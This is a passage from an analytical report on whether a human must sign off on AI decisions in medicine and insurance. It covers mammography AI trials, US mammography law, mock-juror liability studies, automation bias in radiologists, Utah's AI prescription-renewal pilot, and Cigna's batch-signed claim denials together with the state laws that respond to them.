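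The 12% fall in interval cancers, about 82 cancers against 93, was not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance. The trial's main test was whether AI support would raise the rate by more than 20%. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, which narrowly ruled that out.

Sensitivity improved significantly, mostly because radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening. Interval cancers, which turn up between screenings, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The next screening round would probably have caught many of the extra cancers, and some might never have caused harm. Finding a cancer one round earlier can still matter a great deal to the patient.

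MASAI is strong evidence that a screening programme can drop most second readings. It didn't test reading mammograms without any radiologist, and the AI's scores give some reason for caution about that. On Norwegian mammograms, the same version of the software gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the mammograms showing the other 12.9%. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%.

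### Mammograms that nobody reads

ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier trial, compared AI alone with two radiologists on the same women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as the two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). AI had already roughly matched the detection rate of two radiologists, the standard in European programmes.

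A Spanish trial published in March 2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), came closer to testing a practical service. It put the exams of 31,301 women through two processes in parallel. In one, two radiologists read every exam without AI. In the other, AI cleared the exams it scored from 1 to 7, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. About 70% of exams scored in that range, according to Bahl (2026) in *Breast Imaging in Focus*.

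The second process needed 63.6% less reading and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. It also recalled 5.5% of women instead of 4.8%, or about seven more recalls for each extra cancer found, and failed the trial's test for an acceptable recall rate. Two radiologists also read every exam in the ordinary way, which made the trial safe because no woman depended on the AI alone. But this meant the trial couldn't show how a service would perform if nobody read the low-scoring exams.

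The researchers asked for more work on the legal side of leaving exams unread, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. An earlier simulation had raised the same issue. The researchers who ran it thought that leaving all low-suspicion exams unread would be the most cost-efficient choice, but that it needed a legal framework to be safe for everyone involved, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site.

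In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced European certification (a CE mark) for software that can report clearly normal mammograms by itself. At least one radiologist must still read each of the remaining exams, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. The CE mark lets Vara sell the software for this purpose, but screening programmes still have to decide whether to use it.

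Vara's best-known evidence is PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women in Germany's screening programme. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026) reports that AI-supported reading found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for standard double reading, and recalled slightly fewer women. But radiologists remained responsible for reviewing the mammograms in PRAIM. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the study tested a different mode from the one Vara can now sell.

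The largest new trials won't fill this gap. England's EDITH trial, which started in November 2026, is expected to include nearly 700,000 women over three years. At least one radiologist will read every image, as Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. If the trial goes well, some images may need only one reader in future. An American trial with 400,000 planned participants tests AI as a tool to help radiologists interpret 3D mammograms, according to the registry entry copied in BiotechHunter's *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence*.

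### What the law and the payers require

Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, a clinic in the United States needs a federal certificate to perform mammography, and a qualified "interpreting physician" must interpret the images. Food and Drug Administration regulations require this physician to have a medical licence and training in mammography, and to read at least 960 exams every two years to stay qualified. The written report must include the physician's name.

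The rule requires a licensed physician and sets no accuracy score that software could meet instead, so even software that never missed a cancer would still need a doctor to interpret the scan. That fits the liability explanation, though Congress was trying to improve the quality of mammography rather than to assign blame. The law was aimed at bad human readers and now happens to exclude machines too. Its 960-exam minimum makes sense only as a way of keeping human readers competent.

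Payment rules also give clinics a reason to keep a physician involved. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, defines a screening mammogram as including a physician's interpretation, and part of its fee pays for that reading. A clinic that let AI clear a mammogram alone would therefore risk both its certificate and its fee. Both belong in S, the value of having an accountable signer in the earlier formula.

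European rules vary more. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that European guidelines recommend double reading to find as many cancers as possible. Germany's programme requires two independent radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the published account of PRAIM. A European Union directive on radiation safety, 2013/59/Euratom, makes a practitioner clinically responsible for every medical X-ray, including evaluating the outcome. It is open to argument whether the practitioner must look at each image or could take responsibility for a system that does.

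Vara took the second approach with the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The company built software that tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection and recall rate, and sends all exams back to radiologists if these measures fall outside set limits. According to MedTech Dive, Vara said this helped it meet the oversight requirement. People would then oversee the process instead of each scan, much as Randall expected in software.

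Whether a human second reader stays seems to depend on AI capability. England will change its screening process only if EDITH shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as the current process, and the rule seems likely to change if it does. British radiologists also have little reason to protect this work, since the country has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs.

It is harder to say why the last human reader remains. American law would require one however good the AI became, but Congress hasn't yet had to decide whether to keep that rule despite good evidence that AI can read mammograms alone, because none of these trials followed women whose mammograms no person had read. For now, the law and doubts about AI both favour keeping a human reader. If a European programme used Vara's system for several years without a rise in interval cancers, those doubts would explain the American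 rule much less well.

### How jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI

A radiologist who misses a cancer can be sued for negligence, and the AI's output may become evidence. In a randomised study in 2025, Bernstein, Baird and colleagues tested how that evidence would affect jurors. They gave 1,334 members of the public, in groups of 652 and 682, a written account of a lawsuit against a radiologist. Each group read about one case, either a missed brain bleed or a missed lung cancer. The participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

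There were five versions of each case. In one, no AI was involved. In the others, AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned the AI's error rate. These are the shares who sided with the patient, from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*:

| What jurors learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---:|---:|
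| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors were more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had disagreed with a correct AI. In the brain-bleed case, disagreeing raised the share who did so by almost 17 percentage points compared with using no AI. When the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, this gave the radiologist no statistically clear protection unless jurors also heard how rarely the AI missed anything. Those jurors may have concluded that the bleed was hard to see.

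In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein explains that people tend to think of AI as magic and always right. Error rates corrected that impression, and they could help the defence even more in mammography. About 12% of exams in MASAI's AI group got the top score, but screening found cancer in only 0.64% of the women, so a lawyer could count more than nine in ten top scores as false alarms.

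*How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, a March 2026 follow-up from Penn State, varied when the radiologist looked at the scan. The 282 mock jurors read about the same brain bleed, which AI had flagged and the radiologist had dismissed. Nearly 75% found against a radiologist who had looked once, after the AI, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked both before and after. The second look had found nothing, but it made the radiologist seem more careful.

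In the trials, AI saved time when it read the mammograms first and people read less, but American radiologists who want to protect themselves in court have a reason to read every mammogram twice.

The legal risk also gives radiologists a reason to go along with the AI's alarms. Baird, a co-author of both studies, says that if a radiologist disagrees with AI and turns out to be wrong, "this will be used against you". Suppose a radiologist recalls a patient whenever the personal risk of missing a cancer outweighs the trouble of an unnecessary recall. If the chance of losing a lawsuit rises from 56.3% to 72.9%, a radiologist who used to recall at a 2% chance of cancer would now do so at about 1.5%. This lowers the radiologist's legal risk, but patients go through more tests and anxiety, and they or their insurers pay for the tests.

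A radiologist who wrongly agrees with AI that a scan is normal seems to be no worse off in court than one who had no AI. So liability encourages radiologists to act when AI flags a scan, but gives them little extra reason to search for what it missed.

The participants, however, were responding to written stories, none of which involved a mammogram, and they heard no expert witnesses. Most real malpractice claims also settle before a jury hears them. The European trials can't supply the missing evidence, because their radiologists worked under different legal systems. Sweden, for instance, compensates injured patients through an insurance scheme that doesn't require them to prove negligence. MASAI's unchanged specificity is therefore weak evidence that American radiologists wouldn't recall more women.

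### What radiologists do when the AI is wrong

The last reader is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* with 27 radiologists and a fake AI system whose suggestions the researchers chose.

Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide on the next step. For the first ten, the supposed AI always suggested the right category, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. It was then wrong on 12 of the remaining 40. The shares of mammograms that they rated correctly were:

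| Experience | Number of radiologists | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI was wrong, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Experience helped most when the AI overstated the danger, because inexperienced radiologists were much more likely to accept its inflated ratings.

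The size of the drop is probably misleading. The mammograms with wrong suggestions were different from those with right ones, so the results can't show how the same radiologists would have rated them without help. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. No patients were at risk, which might have made the radiologists less careful. Dratsch suggests that making radiologists feel accountable for their own decisions could reduce the bias, but the experiment didn't test that.

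Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham came closer to real conditions in a pilot study published in July 2026. AuntMinnie reports that ten readers looked at 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, while cameras tracked their eyes. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader caught 71% of these without AI and 39% with it. With AI, readers also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often and for slightly shorter periods.

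The readers did better with false alarms. On 14 normal mammograms where the AI had marked something, they cleared 39%, up from 21% without AI. On one of these, the AI gave its marks suspicion scores of only 10% and 35%, and the number of readers who wrongly marked the mammogram for recall fell from six to two. The low scores may have reassured them. The study was small, and two thirds of its cases were cancers, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening. It also took place outside a clinic, so readers had no lawsuit to fear if they dismissed an alarm.

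Results on experienced readers are mixed. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that false alarms reduced the share of brain scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63.3%. The study had only nine readers and tested false alarms, not missed findings.

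These findings are consistent with MASAI. A radiologist can become worse at catching the AI's mistakes while the two together find more cancers, because the AI flags many that the radiologist would have missed. But the findings do mean that a radiologist's accuracy working alone is a poor guide to how well they will check an AI.

### How much reading for one more cancer?

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 past exams. The study gives some idea of what the last human reader adds on mammograms that AI rates as low-risk. If radiologists had read only the exams the AI rated as high-risk, they would have done about 70% less reading and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

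Suppose screening finds six cancers per 1,000 women and the saving means that 700 of every 1,000 exams go unread. Those 700 would contain about 0.16 cancers that radiologists would have caught, or one in every 4,300 exams. At 30 seconds an exam, roughly the pace in the Nottingham study, a radiologist would need about 36 hours to find one of these cancers. If readers catch barely half as many cancers when the AI hasn't marked them, as in that study, finding one would take about 65 hours.

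These numbers come from different studies and are only a rough guide. But spending one or two weeks of a radiologist's time to find a cancer early isn't obviously unreasonable, so a health service could keep the last reader for medical reasons alone. It could also decide that those hours would do more good elsewhere, especially if women with suspicious scans are waiting for further tests. An American clinic doesn't have that choice, because federal law requires the physician's reading whether it finds one cancer in 4,300 exams or none.

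## Medical decisions that AI makes without a doctor's signature

Federal law requires a physician to read every American mammogram, but not every photograph of the back of the eye. Since 2018, clinics have been able to test diabetic patients for eye disease with software whose results no doctor has to confirm. In October 2025, Utah agreed to let an AI system renew prescriptions. These cases come close to testing what happens when a doctor no longer has to sign off, although doctors in Utah were still approving every renewal nine months later.

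### A diabetic eye test

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, can threaten a patient's sight before they notice anything wrong. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, lets a primary care clinic check for it. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* treats the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) decision to allow this and Europe's approval of ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, as important precedents.

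The FDA relied on a trial that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues published in 2018. They tested 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites, where staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after a few hours' training. A specialist centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. Among the 819 people with complete results, the software caught 87.2% of those with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 90.7% of those without it. The targets set in advance were 85% and 82.5%. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software, but the fixed targets and outside grading left less room for his interest to affect the result.

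Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients and 100 of them have more than mild retinopathy. At those rates, the software would miss about 13 of the 100 and refer about 84 patients who don't have the condition to a specialist. If a specialist read the photographs instead, the specialist would be responsible for any missed cases. The software's maker has said that it accepts responsibility for the software's diagnoses when clinics use it as directed, and that it carries malpractice insurance.

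The American Medical Association adopted a similar position in 2019, stating that developers of autonomous AI are best placed to manage liability for a system's failures and misdiagnoses, and must accept it, for example by carrying insurance. This protects doctors from paying for a machine's mistakes. It also makes sense as safety policy, because it puts L, the loss from an uncaught error in the earlier formula, on the company that can reduce e, the error rate. A clinic can still be liable for its own mistakes, such as failing to refer a patient who tested positive.

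Capability came first in this case. The company ran a trial, and the FDA judged the results without making insurance a condition. The maker's promise to pay for mistakes probably reassured clinics, but it couldn't have replaced the trial. The limits on use also reflect what the trial could show. The FDA allowed the test only for adults with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and told clinics not to use it on patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss. The test doesn't check for other eye diseases, such as glaucoma.

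Few clinics used tests of this kind in the first five years. In a study of American insurance claims in the journal NEJM AI, about 15,000 claims up to June 2023 were for AI retinopathy tests. About 38 million Americans have diabetes. The claims data were incomplete, but even ten times as many tests would have reached well under 1% of Americans with diabetes.

Sign-off rules can't explain this, because the test didn't need a doctor's signature. Payment is a better explanation. The test had no billing code of its own until 2021, and Medicare set no national price until 2022. A clinic also has to buy a camera and find staff time to take the photographs, and a positive result helps only if the patient then sees a specialist.

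### Utah's waiver

Utah's AI office can set aside a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces it agrees, an arrangement lawmakers call a regulatory sandbox. In October 2025, the office and the state's licensing division signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot answers health questions. They published it as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026).

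To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. Doctronic's software checks the prescription against a national database, then asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it sends the prescription to a pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose.

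The agreement lists 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) says the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is looser than it sounds, because the list includes metformin and statins, and the memo explains that kidney tests matter for patients on metformin and liver tests for those on statins.

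Under the agreement, a doctor would approve each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor would review every decision afterwards. From then on, doctors would check 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

The state later tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, doctors must now review 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, and the office must approve the move to the next phase. If the groups match the nine classes in the drug list, doctors will have to review at least 2,250 renewals before the last group moves on.

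Reviewing more renewals matters because serious mistakes may be rare. If doctors found no serious mistakes in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. Doctronic expected tens of thousands of patients in the first year, so a rate near that limit could mean hundreds of serious mistakes.

### The name on the prescription

Even in the later phases in Utah, every prescription is issued under a named doctor's licence. After the first phase, however, the signature no longer means that the doctor has seen the request before the patient collects the drug.

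The state's licensing division promised not to discipline a doctor just for being the named prescriber, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. The office tells patients in its FAQ that a clinician remains responsible and that the licensing standards are "untouched". The standards still exist, but the division has agreed not to enforce some of them for these prescriptions. The arrangement comes close to an official rubber stamp, though the pharmacist knows that an AI made the decision.

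The waiver covers discipline, but an injured patient keeps every legal remedy and could presumably sue the named doctor as well as Doctronic. Nolan (2026) reports in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* that Doctronic has a malpractice policy covering the AI, and that the company says this policy holds the system to the same legal standards as a doctor. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told IT Brief UK that if patients have problems, "whether it's caused by the AI or not - we will take the risk."

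Doctronic's terms of service were much less generous. The state's May memo quotes a clause under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and another that capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The company could have used these terms against most patients who sued over a dangerous renewal, if a court enforced them. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated slide deck for the state's medical board, lists updated terms that "clarify liability" among the changes to the pilot.

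The signed agreement also had no clause requiring malpractice insurance. According to the office's current FAQ, companies must insure themselves against AI-related claims, or set aside their own money, before they enrol a patient. Even with insurance, what the company owes is uncertain. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't decided whether Doctronic has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs, mostly because nobody has brought them the question.

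Doctronic needed Utah to exempt it from the rule that only licensed people may prescribe. A clear assignment of liability can't be what allowed the AI to prescribe, because the state was still fixing the liability terms in May, seven months after it signed the agreement.

### What the reviewing doctors found

Doctronic's best-known figure is that its AI matches doctors 99.2% of the time. According to its proposal to the state, which is attached to the agreement, this is how often the AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in a study of 500 urgent-care video and phone consultations. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, which didn't test renewals. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the same cases.

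Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports more relevant numbers from the pilot itself, taken from a data sheet that the state published in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

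The 97% figure favors the AI because it counts agreement from either of two doctors. But the 9% that the first doctor questioned isn't an error rate, since a doctor who asks for more information hasn't necessarily found a mistake. According to the state's slides, doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. If so, the disagreements may reflect differences among doctors as well as AI errors.

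Neither doctor found the remaining 3% of recommended renewals, or 30 in every 1,000, appropriate on the information the AI had gathered. Without the review, those prescriptions would have gone to a pharmacy, though most may have been harmless. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident to it. Doctronic's own analyses, summarised in the report, rated the disagreements so far as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. The reviewers also found the AI too cautious in 31% of the cases it escalated on clinical grounds, which delays patients but is a safer kind of mistake.

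The sample was small, and the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic. The state has since started an independent review. An outside security test found weaknesses that someone trying to fool the system might exploit, though the office thought they were unlikely to harm typical users.

### The medical board objects

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned about the pilot after it had gone live. In April, 11 of its members wrote to the state urging it to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that a refill is a clinical decision because a doctor has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether the drug still works, and whether the patient has started taking anything that interacts with it.

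Officials refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they said that practising clinicians had vetted the plan and a doctor was approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. That answered the board's worry about how the pilot was running in April, but not its worry about later phases, when the pilot is supposed to remove the doctor's approval. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) also raised the concern about later phases in May, warning that human review would become occasional instead of continuous.

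The AMA objected too, even though Doctronic had offered much of what the association asked of developers in 2019. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Nolan that medicine also requires judgment, context and accountability, and that physicians "must remain responsible for clinical decisions". The profession, at least, does not see a company's acceptance of financial liability as a full substitute for a doctor's decision.

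The board described how doctors should handle refills, but according to the state's memo, a covering doctor in many practices works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Utah also already lets a pharmacist give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. If doctors often approve refills with a quick click, an AI that asks every patient about side effects might check more than the doctor it replaces. The office admitted, though, that nobody has good national data on how closely doctors review refill requests.

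The office also conceded the board's main medical point. Emergency doctors often prescribe without a full record, but they can examine the patient. Doctronic's users have long-term illnesses, for which past test results matter most, and the software has mainly a list of dispensed drugs and the patient's answers. The office considered requiring access to health records, then recommended that Doctronic only encourage it or offer a free video visit, because a strict rule would shut out patients without a regular doctor.

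Utah brought doctors back into decisions about the riskiest drugs. It removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and a painkiller containing butalbital from the program. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the memo proposed questions about bleeding before each refill, a doctor's visit at about 90 days and a doctor's review twice a year after that. Utah would have had no reason to treat blood thinners differently from allergy pills if it had cared only about having someone to sue.

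### Still in the first phase

*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every refill, although early coverage had described AI prescribing with no doctor involved. It also reported that the company expected full automation soon. The agreement's first term ended in October, and the office treats any extension as a new decision.

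The waiver therefore made it legal to remove the doctor, but the state made the removal depend on results, which is closer to the capability explanation than to the liability one. Unlike with the eye test, where the trial came before the permission, Utah gave permission first and is now collecting the evidence on its own residents, with doctors there to catch mistakes during the first phase.

### More AI prescribers

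Utah has since approved other pilots. Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric drugs, except antipsychotics and benzodiazepines, and the Utah Department of Commerce requires it to hand over any patient who shows signs of mania or suicidal thoughts. Nolla Health's AI writes first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It may choose only from approved topical treatments and doesn't treat severe cases.

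| Doctor's role | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla Health, acne |
|---|---|---|
| Approves before issue | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per drug group | First 100 patients |
| Reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | 500 patients, daily |
| Checks a sample | 5–10%, monthly | Weekly |

Starting a treatment takes more judgment than renewing one, yet Nolla needs fewer approved cases, probably because a wrong acne cream does little damage. According to its FAQ, the office is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. A hundred cases without a serious mistake would rule out only serious-mistake rates above about 3%. A 3% rate might be tolerable for acne but clearly wouldn't be for blood thinners.

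Some limits have little to do with how good the AI is. A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it's unclear whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review, and whether only a licensed human may prescribe. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

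Patients also get drug advice from chatbots that no state has approved. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, describe a test in which ChatGPT found no interaction between the Covid drug Paxlovid and the heart drug verapamil, a dangerous combination. They argue that malpractice law may come to require doctors to ask patients what an AI has told them. Doctors could then have a duty to check AI advice they never requested and can't see.

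Other states may follow Utah. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, which, like Texas and Delaware, has a sandbox, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. In Congress, Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers seek waivers from federal rules for up to ten years. The Healthy Technology Act, a House bill from January 2025, would let an AI qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it, so the legal right to sign would depend partly on proof of performance.

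Utah officials have similarly suggested to their medical board that the AI itself be licensed after FDA-evaluated training and a "digital residency" monitored by the state. The licensing division could then suspend the AI as it would a doctor. A suspension would immediately stop all of the system's prescriptions and cost its maker the income from them, which may be enough to make the maker careful.

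## Legal duties to have a person make the decision

Utah waived a rule so that software could approve prescription refills, but American states have been much more reluctant to let software deny requests. An insurer can usually let a computer approve a claim, but in many states a doctor must review the claim before the insurer refuses to pay on medical grounds. European law also restricts automated decisions about loans, jobs and much else. Because these rules require a human decision, they are a good test of what people do when they are in the loop mainly because of the law.

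### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, met this requirement. Cigna kept a list, called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), of the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses. When a bill arrived, software compared the treatment with the diagnosis. If the two didn't match, it marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. According to former staff, the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took 10 seconds.

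Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Few of those claims could have had a careful review. Even if the doctors had spent no time on the others, they could have given a full minute to only one claim in 50.

PxDx mostly applied to tests and treatments that cost a few hundred dollars. An ordinary denial, which a nurse screens and a doctor reviews, could cost Cigna just as much to process, so paying the bill had often been cheaper. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. A proper review would probably have cost more than that. A rule requiring doctors to read every file could therefore have protected patients even if the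 doctors never caught a mistake, because Cigna would have had good reason to go back to paying the claims.

A software or engineering firm usually loses money when its reviewer misses an error, but an insurer that wrongly refuses a $350 blood test keeps the $350 unless the patient appeals. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. In the earlier formula, the patient bears most of L, the loss from an uncaught error. A doctor who catches errors costs the insurer money, so the insurer's benefit from the doctor is S, the value of having a signer at all.

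Cigna kept doctors in the process because refusing a claim on medical grounds required a doctor, not because the software needed checking. PxDx was a lookup list, much simpler than today's AI, and Cigna trusted it enough to let the denials through almost unread. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, automatically block payment of wrongly coded claims, but that system doesn't refuse claims on medical grounds.

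A doctor who reads the file can still make the wrong decision. Cigna refused to pay for a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, even though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer reversed the decision seven months after the test.

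Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to pay for routine screenings faster, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody lost care.

### Is pushing the button a decision?

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that doctors had made the decisions, since doctors had signed the denials. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that Cigna couldn't reasonably interpret that promise to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025).

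The judge applied the same reasoning to a California statute that lets only a licensed physician or another competent health professional deny care as medically unnecessary. According to the order, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm. The order doesn't establish this as fact, because at this stage a judge assumes that what the patients say is true.

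Cigna says in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

The case is still undecided. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, and the two sides proposed March 2027 as the date to finish arguing whether the patients can sue as a class. Another class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

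### Would the newer laws stop batch signing?

In September 2024, California passed *Senate Bill No. 1120*, which prohibits AI, algorithms and other software used in insurance reviews from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a qualified clinician may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. When an insurer writes to a provider about a denial, it must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The state can inspect the software and fine a health plan for each failure to comply.

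The rule on evidence would make it unlawful to sign a batch of denials without looking at any patient's history. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, only maximums, such as five business days for an ordinary request. It doesn't require the insurer to record which documents the clinician opened, or to report how often clinicians disagree with the software. An inspector would have to work out from other evidence whether anyone had read the file.

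Arizona's law comes closest to banning batch review of denials. It requires a medical director to "individually review" each denial and use independent medical judgment, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. The law took effect on 1 July 2026, according to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives. The American Medical Association notes that earlier drafts focused on AI, while the final law covers every denial on grounds of medical necessity. That seems an improvement, since an insurer can't avoid the rule by arguing that its software is only a list and not AI.

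Arizona and three other states passed such laws in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) counts six more states in 2026, while RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts seven. Many of these laws prohibit using AI as the sole basis for a denial. That is a weak test, because a doctor who glances at the software's answer and agrees can claim to have added a second basis.

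A few of the new laws require more information. According to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), Iowa requires the review organisation to attest in writing to the reviewer's qualifications, and Washington requires insurers to report the percentage of prior authorization (insurer approval before treatment) denials that AI aided. Neither requirement would reveal rubber-stamping. Cigna's directors were qualified doctors, and a report that AI aided 90% of denials wouldn't show how often a doctor rejected its advice.

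The federal government has put similar limits on Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of traditional Medicare. According to Holland & Knight (2026), these plans may use AI to help with prior authorization, but the tools must account for the patient's own condition.

Traditional Medicare began its own trial, the WISeR model (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in January 2026. In six states, technology companies screen certain services, including some skin substitutes, nerve stimulator implants and knee surgery for arthritis. Their AI can recommend a refusal, but a licensed clinician has to make it. Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, so the clinician works for a company that earns more when it refuses more. To counter this, Medicare adjusts the payments for quality, audits decisions and lets providers resubmit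 refused requests. These safeguards may work, but they depend on someone finding the wrong refusals afterwards. The programme's terms don't set a minimum time for the clinician's review or require a particular override rate.

A required override rate would be a bad idea anyway, because clinicians could meet it by reversing sound decisions. A check on staffing seems more promising. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit on real review as

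**V × L ≤ C**

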